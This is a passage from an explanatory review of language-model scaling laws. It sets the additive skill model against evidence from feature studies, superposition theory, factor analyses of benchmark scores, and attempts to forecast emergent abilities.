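This doesn't refute the fixed list, because two runs that had learned the answers to the same half of the questions and guessed the rest would also have a κ of 0.5. A high κ doesn't show that two models have the same skills, either. It peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, when accuracy had barely begun to improve, and van der Wal and colleagues suspect that all the runs were choosing the same wrong answers. A better test, which their 50 runs would allow up to at least 410 million parameters, is to check whether the loss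 on a given token drops at the same model size in every run. Michaud and colleagues couldn't do this because they had only one run per size.

### Features inside the network

The same behaviour can come from different mechanisms, so some researchers have looked for shared features. A feature is a direction in the network's internal state that becomes active for a recognizable kind of input, such as legal language. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) follows features through training with a crosscoder, which describes many snapshots of a network using one shared dictionary of features. The paper applies this method to 32 snapshots of each of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters.

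In both models, most features that were absent at the start began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000, some abruptly and others gradually. Most lasted for more than 60 per cent of the snapshots, which fits the idea that a network keeps what it has learned. In the larger model, features that respond to the previous token appeared mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and those that complete repeated patterns mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Ge and colleagues had a language model rate the complexity of 100 features from the smaller model. The more complex features tended to peak later, though the correlation was only 0.31. They fitted a separate dictionary to each model size, so they can't tell whether the larger model contains the smaller one's features.

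Features can also change after they form. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) reports features that start as detectors of particular tokens and later respond to a whole category, such as nouns derived from verbs, even after the model's accuracy has levelled off. It is not obvious how a list of skills would record this change. Counting the token detector and the category detector as two skills would mean that the network had replaced one skill with another.

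In the most direct comparison across model sizes, most features appeared within a narrow range of sizes rather than steadily. In *The Birth of Knowledge*, Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) extracted features from Pythia's 12-billion-parameter model as it read exam questions, labelled the features with concepts such as economic growth, and checked which were active in smaller models. Fewer than 5 per cent were active in models below 200 million parameters, and about 95 per cent were active at 410 million.

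This jump may come from the method, in which case it doesn't show that nearly all the concepts entered the list at once. The researchers rotated each smaller model's internal states to match those of the largest model as closely as possible and then applied the largest model's features. A small model that represented economics in its own way would seem to lack the concept. Van der Wal and colleagues fitted probes to each model separately and found steady improvement with size.

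Even for a single network, the list of features depends on the tool used to find them. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose that dictionaries trained from different random starting points contain partly different features. Two models could therefore have different feature lists even if they worked in the same way.

### Skills that share neurons

If each skill had its own neurons, one could delete a skill by removing those neurons. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark tried this on networks that had learned two groups of parity tasks, each made of three simple tasks and one that combined them. They wanted to remove a network's ability to do one group's combined task while keeping its ability to do the other's. They ranked the neurons by how much deleting each one changed the loss on the task they wanted to keep, and removed those with the smallest effect first.

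Accuracy on the task the researchers wanted to keep fell quickly as they removed neurons, but it recovered after 1,000 further training steps, too few to learn the task from scratch. When they removed as many neurons as they could without losing the ability to recover this task, they could often partly recover the unwanted task too. The overlap between the two tasks varied with the network's random starting point, and in some networks the tasks separated cleanly. Ordinary training doesn't reward a network for keeping skills apart. When the researchers trained further on the task they wanted to keep and added a penalty that pushes whole neurons towards zero, they could remove more neurons, and the unwanted task no longer came back.

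The scaling derivation can hold even if skills share neurons. It requires the number of skills to grow in proportion to the number of parameters, which could happen even if every skill were spread over the whole network. But the derivation may not hold if skills that share neurons also interfere with one another, because the network can then make errors on skills it has already learned, and these errors add to the loss.

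### Features that share dimensions

A layer's internal state is a list of m numbers, and m is called the network's width. If m = 3, at most three directions can be at right angles to one another, so a network that gives each feature its own right-angled direction can represent only three features. Changing one of these features doesn't affect the readings of the others. The network could instead represent six features by using directions that are not all at right angles, but then changing one feature would affect the readings of some others, which is called interference. Representing more features than the network has dimensions is called superposition, and it works best when few features are active at the same time.

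Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, asked how superposition affects scaling laws. Their toy network compresses n features into m numbers and is trained to reconstruct the original values. Feature k is active with probability p_k and has a random strength v between 0 and 2. The loss is the squared error. They controlled the amount of superposition with a training term that either shrinks the features' vectors or pushes them towards length 1.

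When superposition is weak, the network represents the m most common features perfectly and ignores the rest. An ignored feature costs v² whenever it is active, which averages 4/3, so

loss ≈ (4/3) · (p_(m+1) + p_(m+2) + …) ∝ m^(−α).

This is the additive skill model, with one skill per dimension.

When superposition is strong, the network represents every feature, so none of the error comes from missing features. Let W_i be the vector for feature i, with length close to 1. If only feature j is active, with value v, the reading for feature i contains a false signal of v·(W_i·W_j), where W_i·W_j is the overlap between the two vectors. The squared error is therefore proportional to the squared overlap.

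The width determines how small that overlap can be. A vector of length 1 has m components along m right-angled axes, and their squares add up to 1, so the average squared component is 1/m. A randomly chosen vector therefore has an average squared overlap of 1/m with any other. Careful arrangement can't do much better, because with n vectors the largest squared overlap is at least

(n − m) / (m(n − 1)),

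which is close to 1/m when n is much larger than m. The loss from interference then falls as 1/m, and the use frequencies affect only the constant in front. Making the network wider improves every feature a little, whereas in the additive skill model it adds new skills and leaves the old ones unchanged.

This argument leaves out how the small errors add up. With 1,000 features in 100 dimensions, each false signal has a squared size of about 0.009·v², but there are 999 of them, and their combined loss would be nine times the loss from ignoring the active feature. The toy network avoids this by subtracting a small threshold from each reading and setting negative results to zero. Liu, Liu and Gore argue that the threshold leaves the exponent unchanged, but they couldn't solve for the best arrangement of vectors, so the main support comes from simulations. With 10,240 features and strong superposition,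 the exponent was 1.01 when the frequencies fell exponentially, 1.0 when they followed a power law and 0.89 when they fell linearly. With weak superposition, the loss followed a power law only if the frequencies did.

### When use frequency sets the exponent again

Only about m²/2 vectors can have overlaps as small as 1/√m with all the others. Any further features have to crowd together, and in the worst case their errors don't shrink as the network gets wider. Their total use frequency is the tail of the power law beyond position m²/2, which is proportional to (m²)^(−α) = m^(−2α). In the simulations with strong superposition, the exponent for width was approximately

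α_m ≈ max(1, 2α),

so use frequency affected it only when α was above 0.5. (Liu, Liu and Gore write the frequencies as p_k ∝ k^(−α), so their α is larger by one.)

| α | Loss from missing features | Increase in width that halves it | Loss under strong superposition | Increase in width that halves it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.083 | m^(−0.083) | 4,200 times | m^(−1) | 2 times |
| 0.5 | m^(−0.5) | 4 times | m^(−1) | 2 times |
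| 1 | m^(−1) | 2 times | m^(−2) | 1.4 times |

It is surprising that the rule takes the maximum. If the loss were a fixed multiple of 1/m plus a fixed multiple of m^(−2α), the term that fell more slowly would dominate in wide networks, so the exponent would be the smaller of the two. Liu, Liu and Gore suggest that when α is large, training concentrates on the common features and makes their interference very small. They present the rule as an observation and can't predict exactly where one regime ends and the other begins. The range of sizes they tested could also affect the result. Their systematic tests used 1,000 features and widths of 10 to 100, and from a width of about 45 there is room for all 1,000 features without crowding.

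For large α, the rule gives the additive exponent again. The number of parameters N in a transformer of fixed depth is roughly proportional to m², so m^(−2α) scales as N^(−α). The number of features that fit without crowding, m²/2, is also proportional to N, as Michaud and colleagues assumed for skills. For α below 0.5, however, the same conversion gives a parameter exponent of 0.5 whatever the frequencies are, so α can't be inferred from the scaling law.

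Language models seem to be in strong superposition. Liu, Liu and Gore treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and looked at the matrix that converts a model's final internal state into token probabilities. Across four model families (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters), the mean squared overlap between tokens' vectors fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the model's width. When they fitted the loss with a separate floor for each combination of model family and test text, the loss above the floor fell as 1/m^α, with α = 0.91 ± 0.04.

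Missing tokens alone would give a much lower value. Token frequency is roughly proportional to 1/rank, so α is close to zero. If a model represented only the m most common of 50,000 tokens, its excess loss would be proportional to ln(50,000/m). The slope would then be about 0.26 at a width of 1,000 and 0.40 at a width of 4,000.

This is good evidence that models represent more tokens than they have dimensions, but tokens aren't skills. A model that represents "Madrid" well can still fail to work out that it is the answer. Liu, Liu and Gore acknowledge that language models also lose accuracy in the layers that process the text, which their toy network doesn't have. Larger models in these families tend to be deeper as well as wider, so an exponent close to 1 for width could partly come from depth. They also didn't derive exponents for data or training steps, so their theory doesn't cover the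 relation between parameters and data that the additive skill model predicts.

### The relation between the two exponents

The additive skill model gives α_N = α and α_D = α/(α+1), so it predicts

α_D = α_N/(α_N + 1)

without any need to know α. In this formula the data exponent is always smaller than the parameter exponent.

An influential 2020 OpenAI study by Jared Kaplan and co-authors found the opposite, with a data exponent larger than the parameter exponent. The parameter exponent was 0.076, which gives a predicted data exponent of 0.071, but the measured value was 0.095. Taken literally, the prediction means that halving the loss takes about 18,000 times as much data, while the measurement implies about 1,500 times. Changing α can't resolve the mismatch, because the predicted data exponent is always smaller than the parameter exponent.

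The Pythia models deviate from the prediction in the other direction. Their parameter exponent is 0.083, so the theory predicts an exponent of 0.077 for training steps, but Michaud and colleagues measured between 0.037 and 0.06. They also plotted exponents from earlier studies, which Pablo Villalobos had collected. Most of the results from Rosenfeld and colleagues had a data exponent below the parameter exponent, as predicted. The Chinchilla results were slightly closer to the predicted relation than to a rival one in which the two exponents are equal. Michaud and colleagues considered the results too messy to settle the question, partly because some studies may have measured training steps rather than the size of a fixed dataset.

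Part of the mess comes from the loss floor, because the OpenAI exponents, like Pythia's, describe the whole loss and not only the excess. If L − L∞ falls as N^(−α_N), the slope of the whole loss on logarithmic axes is

α_N · (L − L∞)/L.

An exponent of 0.35 for the excess would therefore be measured as 0.076 if the excess made up about a fifth of the loss. The same correction applies to data, but with a different fraction, because a finite network leaves some loss that no amount of data removes. Two exponents measured without subtracting the floor can't be used to test the relation, because each is too small by an unknown amount.

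Fits that include a floor give much larger exponents. Google DeepMind's Chinchilla study fitted the formula

L = E + A/N^(α_N) + B/D^(α_D),

where E is the floor. Its parameter exponent of 0.34 predicts a data exponent close to the one it found, 0.25 against 0.28, but the later reanalysis, by Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), gave 0.37 for data. Besiroglu and colleagues put the parameter exponent at 0.35 ± 0.02, and even the top of that range predicts only 0.27. To get a data exponent of 0.37 from the relation, the parameter exponent would have to be 0.59.

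The floor also changes the slope one should expect from the gradient clusters, the only direct estimate of skill frequencies. Michaud and colleagues compared their slope of −1.24 with −1.08, the value that follows from Pythia's exponent without a floor. An exponent of 0.35, like Chinchilla's, would imply a slope of −1.35, which is also within the uncertainty of at least 0.2. If the clustering flattened the slope for language as much as it did on the parity tasks, the true value would be about −1.5. The researchers also left out tokens the model could predict by copying an earlier pattern, which removes one of the most common skills from the count. The estimate is therefore compatible with an α of either 0.08 or 0.5, and because it comes from a single small model, it doesn't show whether a larger one would have the same clusters.

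### Trading parameters for data

The Chinchilla formula also conflicts with the separate limits that parameters and data set in the additive skill model, where the number of skills a network learns is

n = min( N/C, (D/τ)^(1/(α+1)) ).

The excess loss in the Chinchilla formula is the sum of one term for parameters and one for data, whatever the exponents, so increasing either always lowers the loss.

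Suppose the two terms are equal, at 0.1 nats each. Doubling the data reduces the data term to 0.082 nats, which lowers the total excess loss by 9 per cent. Alternatively, a network with 38 per cent fewer parameters could match the original loss using the doubled data. In the additive skill model, if the larger network had just enough data to fill it, the smaller network would always have a higher loss, however much more text it received.

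A list of skills could produce a sum if networks lacked some skills for want of room and different ones for want of data. Let R_N be the total use frequency of the skills that don't fit and R_D that of the skills with too few examples. If the two kinds of failure are independent, the total for all missing skills is

1 − (1 − R_N)(1 − R_D) ≈ R_N + R_D,

which has the same form as the Chinchilla formula. When every skill costs the same, the failures can't be independent, because both limits cut off the same list from the rare end. The shorter cut lies inside the longer one, and only the longer one counts.

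This overlap would disappear if some skills took up more of a network's capacity than others. An obscure fact might need little capacity but rarely appear in the text, while following the syntax of long sentences might need a lot of capacity despite abundant examples. More data would then help with the obscure fact and more parameters with the syntax. The total loss could still be a sum over skills, but ranking skills by how often they are used would no longer determine which ones a network has. Alternatively, larger networks might need fewer examples of each skill, so that τ falls as N grows. More parameters would then help even when data are scarce, but more data still wouldn't help a network that is already full.

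## What test scores show: a few broad abilities or many skills

Language models that do well on one test usually do well on others, which might seem odd if each test draws on its own selection from thousands of separate skills. More than a century ago, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed the same pattern in people's scores on mental tests. He proposed that people differed in a single general ability, which he called g. He also introduced factor analysis, which researchers now apply to language models.

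### How factor analysis works

Suppose that five models take four tests, with these made-up scores:

| Model | Algebra | Logic puzzles | Capital cities | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 25 | 40 | 35 |
| B | 40 | 45 | 50 | 50 |
| C | 50 | 50 | 80 | 75 |
| D | 75 | 80 | 60 | 65 |
| E | 90 | 85 | 90 | 95 |

Scores on algebra and logic puzzles correlate at 0.99, and scores on capital cities and translation at 0.98. The other correlations are lower, between 0.70 and 0.89, because model C beats model D on capitals and translation but loses on algebra and logic.

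Factor analysis explains such a pattern by assuming that every model has a few hidden abilities and that each test depends on them to a different degree. Once every test has the same average and spread, the score of model i on test j is

x_ij = λ_j1 f_i1 + λ_j2 f_i2 + … + e_ij,

where f_i1 is the model's level on the first factor, the loading λ_j1 measures how strongly the test depends on that factor, and e_ij is the part specific to the test, including measurement error. If there is only one factor, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 give a correlation of 0.72. Principal component analysis is a close relative that looks for the directions along which scores vary most, without setting aside the test-specific part.

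In the table, one dimension, close to a model's average score, accounts for about 90 per cent of the variation. The contrast between C and D accounts for nearly all the rest. However, two abilities that tend to rise together, one for algebra and logic and one for capitals and translation, describe the same scores equally well. Researchers can rotate the factors to get either description without changing the fit, so a study that reports one dominant factor and a study that reports several correlated ones may have found the same thing.

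### One factor, three or eight

Burnell, Hao and colleagues analysed 29 models on 27 tasks from the HELM benchmark in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023). The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. Three factors explained 82 per cent of the variance, and the researchers named them comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (plain next-token prediction). The three factors fitted the data poorly by the usual standards, as the researchers expected with so few models, but a Bayesian method better suited to small samples produced nearly the same groups of tasks. The reasoning factor depends heavily on the two versions of the largest InstructGPT model, which scored above 3 on it, while the next best model scored 1.04. It may mostly describe how those two models differed from the rest.

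Newer collections tend to show one factor much larger than the others. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covers 156 models and ten widely used benchmarks. A single factor accounts for 75 per cent of the variance, and every benchmark has a loading above 0.76 on it. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of the harder BIG-Bench tasks, and kept five factors. The largest explained 72 per cent of the variance the tasks shared. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a single dimension approximates the scores on 39 benchmarks well.

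Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found eight factors behind the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks. Some tasks that look alike, such as the question-answering tests GPQA and TriviaQA, fell on different factors. Symbolic mathematics shared a factor with a test of faithful summaries, apparently because both require exactness. The researchers chose eight by keeping factors that explained more variance than a single test would, up to 85 per cent of the total. The first criterion is weak with so few models. If the 44 scores were unrelated random numbers, about 18 factors would meet it by chance in a sample of 60 models.

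To check that their result was stable, Maimon and colleagues removed 30 per cent of the models at random, and all eight factors reappeared with little change. When they forced the analysis to use six or seven factors, some merged or disappeared. Yet one of the eight, social and ethical judgment, has no loading above 0.38. The average of the eight skill scores also predicted people's preferences less well than a plain average of the task scores did. Their correlations with the ranking of 13 models on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers, were 0.73 and about 0.86 respectively.

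| Study | Models | Tests | Factors | How the researchers chose the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 3 | Balance of fit and simplicity |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | 8 | Variance explained |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 1 | Comparison with random data |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 5 | Comparison with random data |

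The number of factors doesn't grow with the number of models, but it depends partly on the choice of tests. Ten benchmarks that all aim at general intelligence are unlikely to reveal a second factor. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the conflicting results to studies that don't meet the method's preconditions. One precondition is a set of tests diverse enough to cover the relevant abilities, which took psychologists decades to assemble for people.

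The results also depend on the scale of the scores. Accuracy can't exceed 100 per cent, so a model that is already good has less room to improve. When Kearns converted the accuracies to a scale that corrects for this and for lucky guesses, the factor that had explained 72 per cent was replaced by two that explained 41 and 37 per cent, followed by one that explained 14 per cent. Kearns argues that the dominant factor was a stand-in for model size and disappears when the analysis includes size. But the new scale split the factor whether or not the analysis included size. Kearns also let the factors correlate, and the three largest all rose with model size, so they may still share a common influence.

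### Why a long list of skills can produce one factor

Godfrey Thomson, a psychologist who argued with Spearman from 1916 onwards, pointed out that a general factor doesn't require a general ability. Suppose that the mind contains a huge number of independent elements, that each person has or lacks each one by chance, and that test j uses a random share a_j of them. Two tests then have a fraction a_j·a_l of the elements in common, and the correlation between their scores is

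a_j·a_l / √(a_j·a_l) = √(a_j·a_l).

One factor with loadings √a_j would produce this pattern. If every test used 56 per cent of the elements, the average correlation would be 0.56, as Burnell and colleagues found, even though no ability in this account is general. Krakauer (2026) notes in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that general intelligence, in the psychological literature, refers to correlations between abilities and not simply to how many there are.

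Thomson's argument is about people who acquire elements independently. In the additive skill model, every language model learns the same skills in the same order, which makes scores on different tests correlate much more strongly. If a model has learned the first n skills, its score on any test is the share of questions that those skills are enough to answer, and that share never falls as n increases. All tests would therefore rank the models in the same order, apart from ties and measurement noise, and n alone would determine every score.

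One dominant factor is therefore consistent with both a long list of skills and a single ability. The additive skill model predicts such a factor, and one ability that improved smoothly would also produce it, because it would rank models in the same order on every test. Factor analysis can test only whether there is a single order. In Epoch AI's benchmark collection, the median rank correlation is 0.79 between benchmarks of the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks of different categories, whereas a single order would put both close to 1.

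Noise explains some of the shortfall. A model that answers half the questions correctly has a standard error of 5 points on a 100-question test, enough to reverse the order of two similar models. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analyse more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard and argue that aggregate scores contain substantial noise from previously unmeasured sources.

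Differences in test difficulty can also create extra factors. For example, five models, ordered from weakest to strongest, might score 20, 80, 100, 100 and 100 on an easy test and 0, 0, 0, 20 and 80 on a hard one. No weaker model outscores a stronger one on either test, but the Pearson correlation between the tests is only 0.42 because the scores rise at different points. A factor analysis that assumes linear relations would need a second factor to separate easy tests from hard ones.

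Difficulty alone probably doesn't explain Kearns's second factor, although it loaded most strongly on some of the harder tasks, such as tracking objects that people swap with one another. The factor explained 16 per cent of the shared variance. After the change of scale, which should have removed much of the distortion, a factor that loaded on similar tasks still explained 14 per cent.

### Differences that one order can't explain

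Stronger evidence against a single ranking of models comes from models that are ahead on one ability and behind on another. Burnell and colleagues compared models before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of instructions and good responses. The smallest GPT-3 model scored −0.51 on the language-modelling factor, and the InstructGPT model of the same size scored −4.00. On the reasoning factor, the largest model's score rose from −0.02 to more than 3 after tuning. Across all 29 models, instruction tuning correlated at −0.50 with language modelling and 0.44 with reasoning.

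A model that only moved further down a fixed list of skills would not get worse at any of them. But the additive skill model fixes the list only for a given kind of text. Instruction tuning changes what a model has to predict, and therefore how often it uses each skill, so tuned models could have a different list. In that case the data don't contradict the theory, but any analysis that mixes tuned and untuned models has to allow for more than one order.

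What a company chooses to train on may also affect which abilities its models develop first. When Epoch AI removed the dominant dimension from its scores, the main remaining pattern was one it called "Claudiness", after Anthropic's Claude models. Maimon and colleagues show two models with almost the same Chatbot Arena rating (1322 and 1316) but very different profiles on the eight factors.

Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, tested how abilities depend on size and data in more detail. They combined scores on 12 benchmarks from 30 families of models, where a family is a set of models that one developer trained in the same way at different sizes. They assumed that a few hidden skills determine all the scores, and that the level of skill k in a model with N parameters and D training tokens is

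θ_k = c_k + b_k1 · ln N + b_k2 · ln D + b_k3 · ln N · ln D.

The starting level c_k varies by family to account for factors such as data quality, while the other coefficients are the same for every family. Each benchmark score is an S-shaped function of a weighted sum of the skills.

Three skills, which Polo and colleagues named reasoning, knowledge and instruction following, gave the best predictions on the combined data. Reasoning depended mainly on the number of parameters and only slightly on the amount of text, while knowledge depended strongly on both. In the additive skill model, parameters and data affect every ability through the same number n, so the increase in parameters that has the same effect as doubling the text should be the same for every ability. Sloth's result fits better with a list of skills in which some are limited by model size and others by the amount of training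 text.

The evidence has gaps, however. Developers often train every size in a family on the same amount of text, as EleutherAI did with Pythia, so the equation can't separate the effect of the amount of text from the family's starting level. Instruction following blended into the other skills when Polo and colleagues allowed only two, and the interpretation no longer held when they allowed four. The pattern for reasoning held with two, three or four skills, but studies don't all use "reasoning" to mean the same thing. Instruction tuning raised reasoning in Burnell and colleagues' data, but sometimes raised and sometimes lowered it in Sloth.

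### How shared growth inflates correlations

All these studies compare models from different years, and almost everything about language models grew over those years, including parameters, training text, computation and fine-tuning effort. If general progress accounts for 70 per cent of the variance on each of two tests, and the remaining variance is unrelated, the scores will have a correlation of 0.7 because of that progress alone.

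Epoch AI acknowledges that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlation between benchmarks that span long periods, even if current models rank differently on them. Some of its correlations also use as few as five models that took both tests. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a Capabilities Index that assigns each model a single capability number and each benchmark a difficulty from the start, so the index can't show whether one dimension is enough. How well that number reproduces the scores is informative, but a good match is easy to get when the models span many years.

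Kearns tried to remove the effect of model size by fitting each task's scores to the number of parameters and analysing what the fit left unexplained. The number of parameters explained between 12 and 52 per cent of the variance, depending on the task. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and a few pairs of tasks became slightly negatively correlated. The variance explained by the leading factor fell by only a fifth.

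This correction is too weak to tell the theories apart. Two models of the same size can be at very different points on the list if one learned from ten times as much text, and the remaining correlation of 0.48 could reflect that difference. It could equally come from a general ability, or from fine-tuning aimed at all the benchmarks together.

The selection of models adds to the problem. Kearns points out that companies may release only the models that did well in their own tests. Public leaderboards also contain many near-copies of the same model. Kearns reports that Ilić and Gignac, who found a general factor accounting for 65.6 per cent of the variance on an earlier version of the leaderboard, had to reduce 3,862 models to 591 to remove the redundancy. A sample of thousands of models may therefore contain far fewer independent cases.

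A better test would compare models that learned from the same text and differ only in size or length of training. If they all learn skills in the same order, the questions a weaker model gets right, apart from lucky guesses, should be a subset of those a stronger model gets right. If each model often succeeds where the other fails, there is no single order. This test needs each model's answers to individual questions, not just overall scores.

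### Forecasting a particular ability

Even if models acquired skills in a single order, knowing a model's position in that order would be of little help in predicting what comes next. Michaud and colleagues' method, which forecasts abilities from how often skills are used, could fill that gap. One first estimates the new skill's use frequency p from a sample of training text, then finds the threshold τ from a skill whose point of emergence is already known. The new skill should appear once the training text reaches D = τ/p tokens.

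Suppose a skill that helps on one token in 10 million appeared after 10 billion tokens of training, so τ is 1,000. A skill that helps on one token in 100 million should then appear after 100 billion. The predicted number of parameters also depends on α, because a skill's rank on the list is proportional to p^(−1/(α+1)). A skill ten times rarer needs 8.4 times the parameters if α is 0.083 and 4.6 times if α is 0.5.

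Each step is difficult in practice. Michaud and colleagues looked for skills by grouping 10,000 tokens, but a skill that helps on one token in 10 million would have only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing in a sample that size. Finding 100 examples of it would take about a billion tokens. Counting every sum in the text instead would overestimate the use of addition, because a model can copy some answers from earlier in the document or recall them from memory. And if most predictions depend on several skills, researchers have to decide which of them each token counts towards.

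Arithmetic gives an idea of the precision needed. LaMDA needed 5.2 times as many parameters as GPT-3 before it began to do three-digit sums. If model size was the limiting factor and only the frequency of sums in the training text differed, sums would have had to be about 6 times as common in GPT-3's text as in LaMDA's for α = 0.083, and about 12 times as common for α = 0.5. Counting the sums in both texts could test that explanation, but other differences, such as how each model splits numbers into tokens, could also change the size at which a model begins to do sums.

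The threshold τ is no more stable, because the number of examples needed to learn a skill depends on what else the network has been trained on, as the experiments on prerequisites showed. So a forecast based on frequency alone can be wrong by a large factor even if the count is exact.

Researchers can also extrapolate from scores without a list of skills. In one of Kearns's experiments, the forecaster saw the bottom 80 per cent of scores on a task and predicted the top 20 per cent. Predictions based only on the number of parameters had an average squared error of 3.56 on Kearns's rescaled accuracies. The error fell to 1.47 with principal components of the models' scores on other tasks, and to 1.16 with factors that took size into account, although the difference between those two could be due to chance. Scores on other tasks are clearly a better guide than size, but researchers can collect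 them only after the model exists.

Sloth avoids this limitation by predicting the hidden skills of a larger model before anyone has tested it. Given only the smallest model of a family, it usually predicted the benchmark scores of the larger ones at least as accurately as a version that treated every benchmark separately. Polo and colleagues also predicted how well the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 would complete code, using its estimated skills and other models' coding results. Because the method needs other models' results on the task, it can't predict an ability that no model has yet shown. The same is true of predicting learning curves from internal states.

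Average loss falls predictably, but it doesn't directly track performance on particular tasks, as Liu and colleagues note, citing Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) among others. This is a bigger problem for the additive skill model than it may appear. If models trained on the same text all follow one list, the loss determines n, and n determines the score on every task. A score could still jump while the loss barely moves, which makes extrapolating from loss unreliable, but two models with the same loss should have the same abilities. The models that had first practised logic or matching brackets ended with the same loss but different accuracy, which contradicts this prediction.

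Snell and co-authors (2024) proposed predicting emergence by fine-tuning models on the task. In the additive skill model, fine-tuning makes a rare skill common. If a small model learns the task this way, it had enough capacity for the skill and lacked only examples, so a larger model might learn it from ordinary text after seeing enough of it. If the small model still fails, it may lack capacity or a prerequisite. Fine-tuning could therefore distinguish a lack of examples from these other obstacles, which counting how often a skill is used can't do. The results could also mislead, because a model might learn a narrow shortcut from the fine-tuning examples that it would never learn from ordinary training.

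### Whether such forecasts can fail

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, separate two claims about scaling. The weak claim is that loss falls according to a power law as computation grows. Finding that loss stops falling would refute it, but they consider it uninteresting by itself, because people care about loss only for what it implies about abilities. The strong claim is that new abilities emerge unexpectedly as loss falls. They argue that this claim can't be falsified because it doesn't specify which abilities will emerge or when, so if a larger model shows nothing new, a defender can always predict that the next one will.

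Part of the trouble is how emergence is defined. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin follow Schaeffer and colleagues in treating it as both sharp and unpredictable. Under that definition, correctly predicting an ability would show that it wasn't emergent, so a successful prediction could never support a claim of emergence. They consider the looser definition, an ability that larger models have and smaller ones lack, too broad. It would make every human ability emergent, including a child's language.

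The additive skill model is easier to test than the strong claim because it predicts that a specific ability will appear at a specific scale. But it becomes hard to falsify if researchers can revise the list of skills later. If an ability appears later than its frequency implies, a defender can say that it needs more examples than others, or that it was really two skills. Liu and colleagues note that quanta can be identified only after training, and that the groups researchers find often don't match any skill a person would recognize. So a named ability that researchers try to forecast, such as multiplying four-digit numbers, may not be on the list.

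A forecaster could avoid this by publishing the ability, the test, the estimated frequency and a range of scales before anyone trained the model. The test would have to be sound, and Rushing and Gomez-Lavin doubt that good tests exist, because they think researchers know too little about how abilities develop in AI systems to be sure that a test measures what its name suggests. Schaeffer and colleagues' results also show that the choice of scoring rule alone could decide whether the forecast came true.
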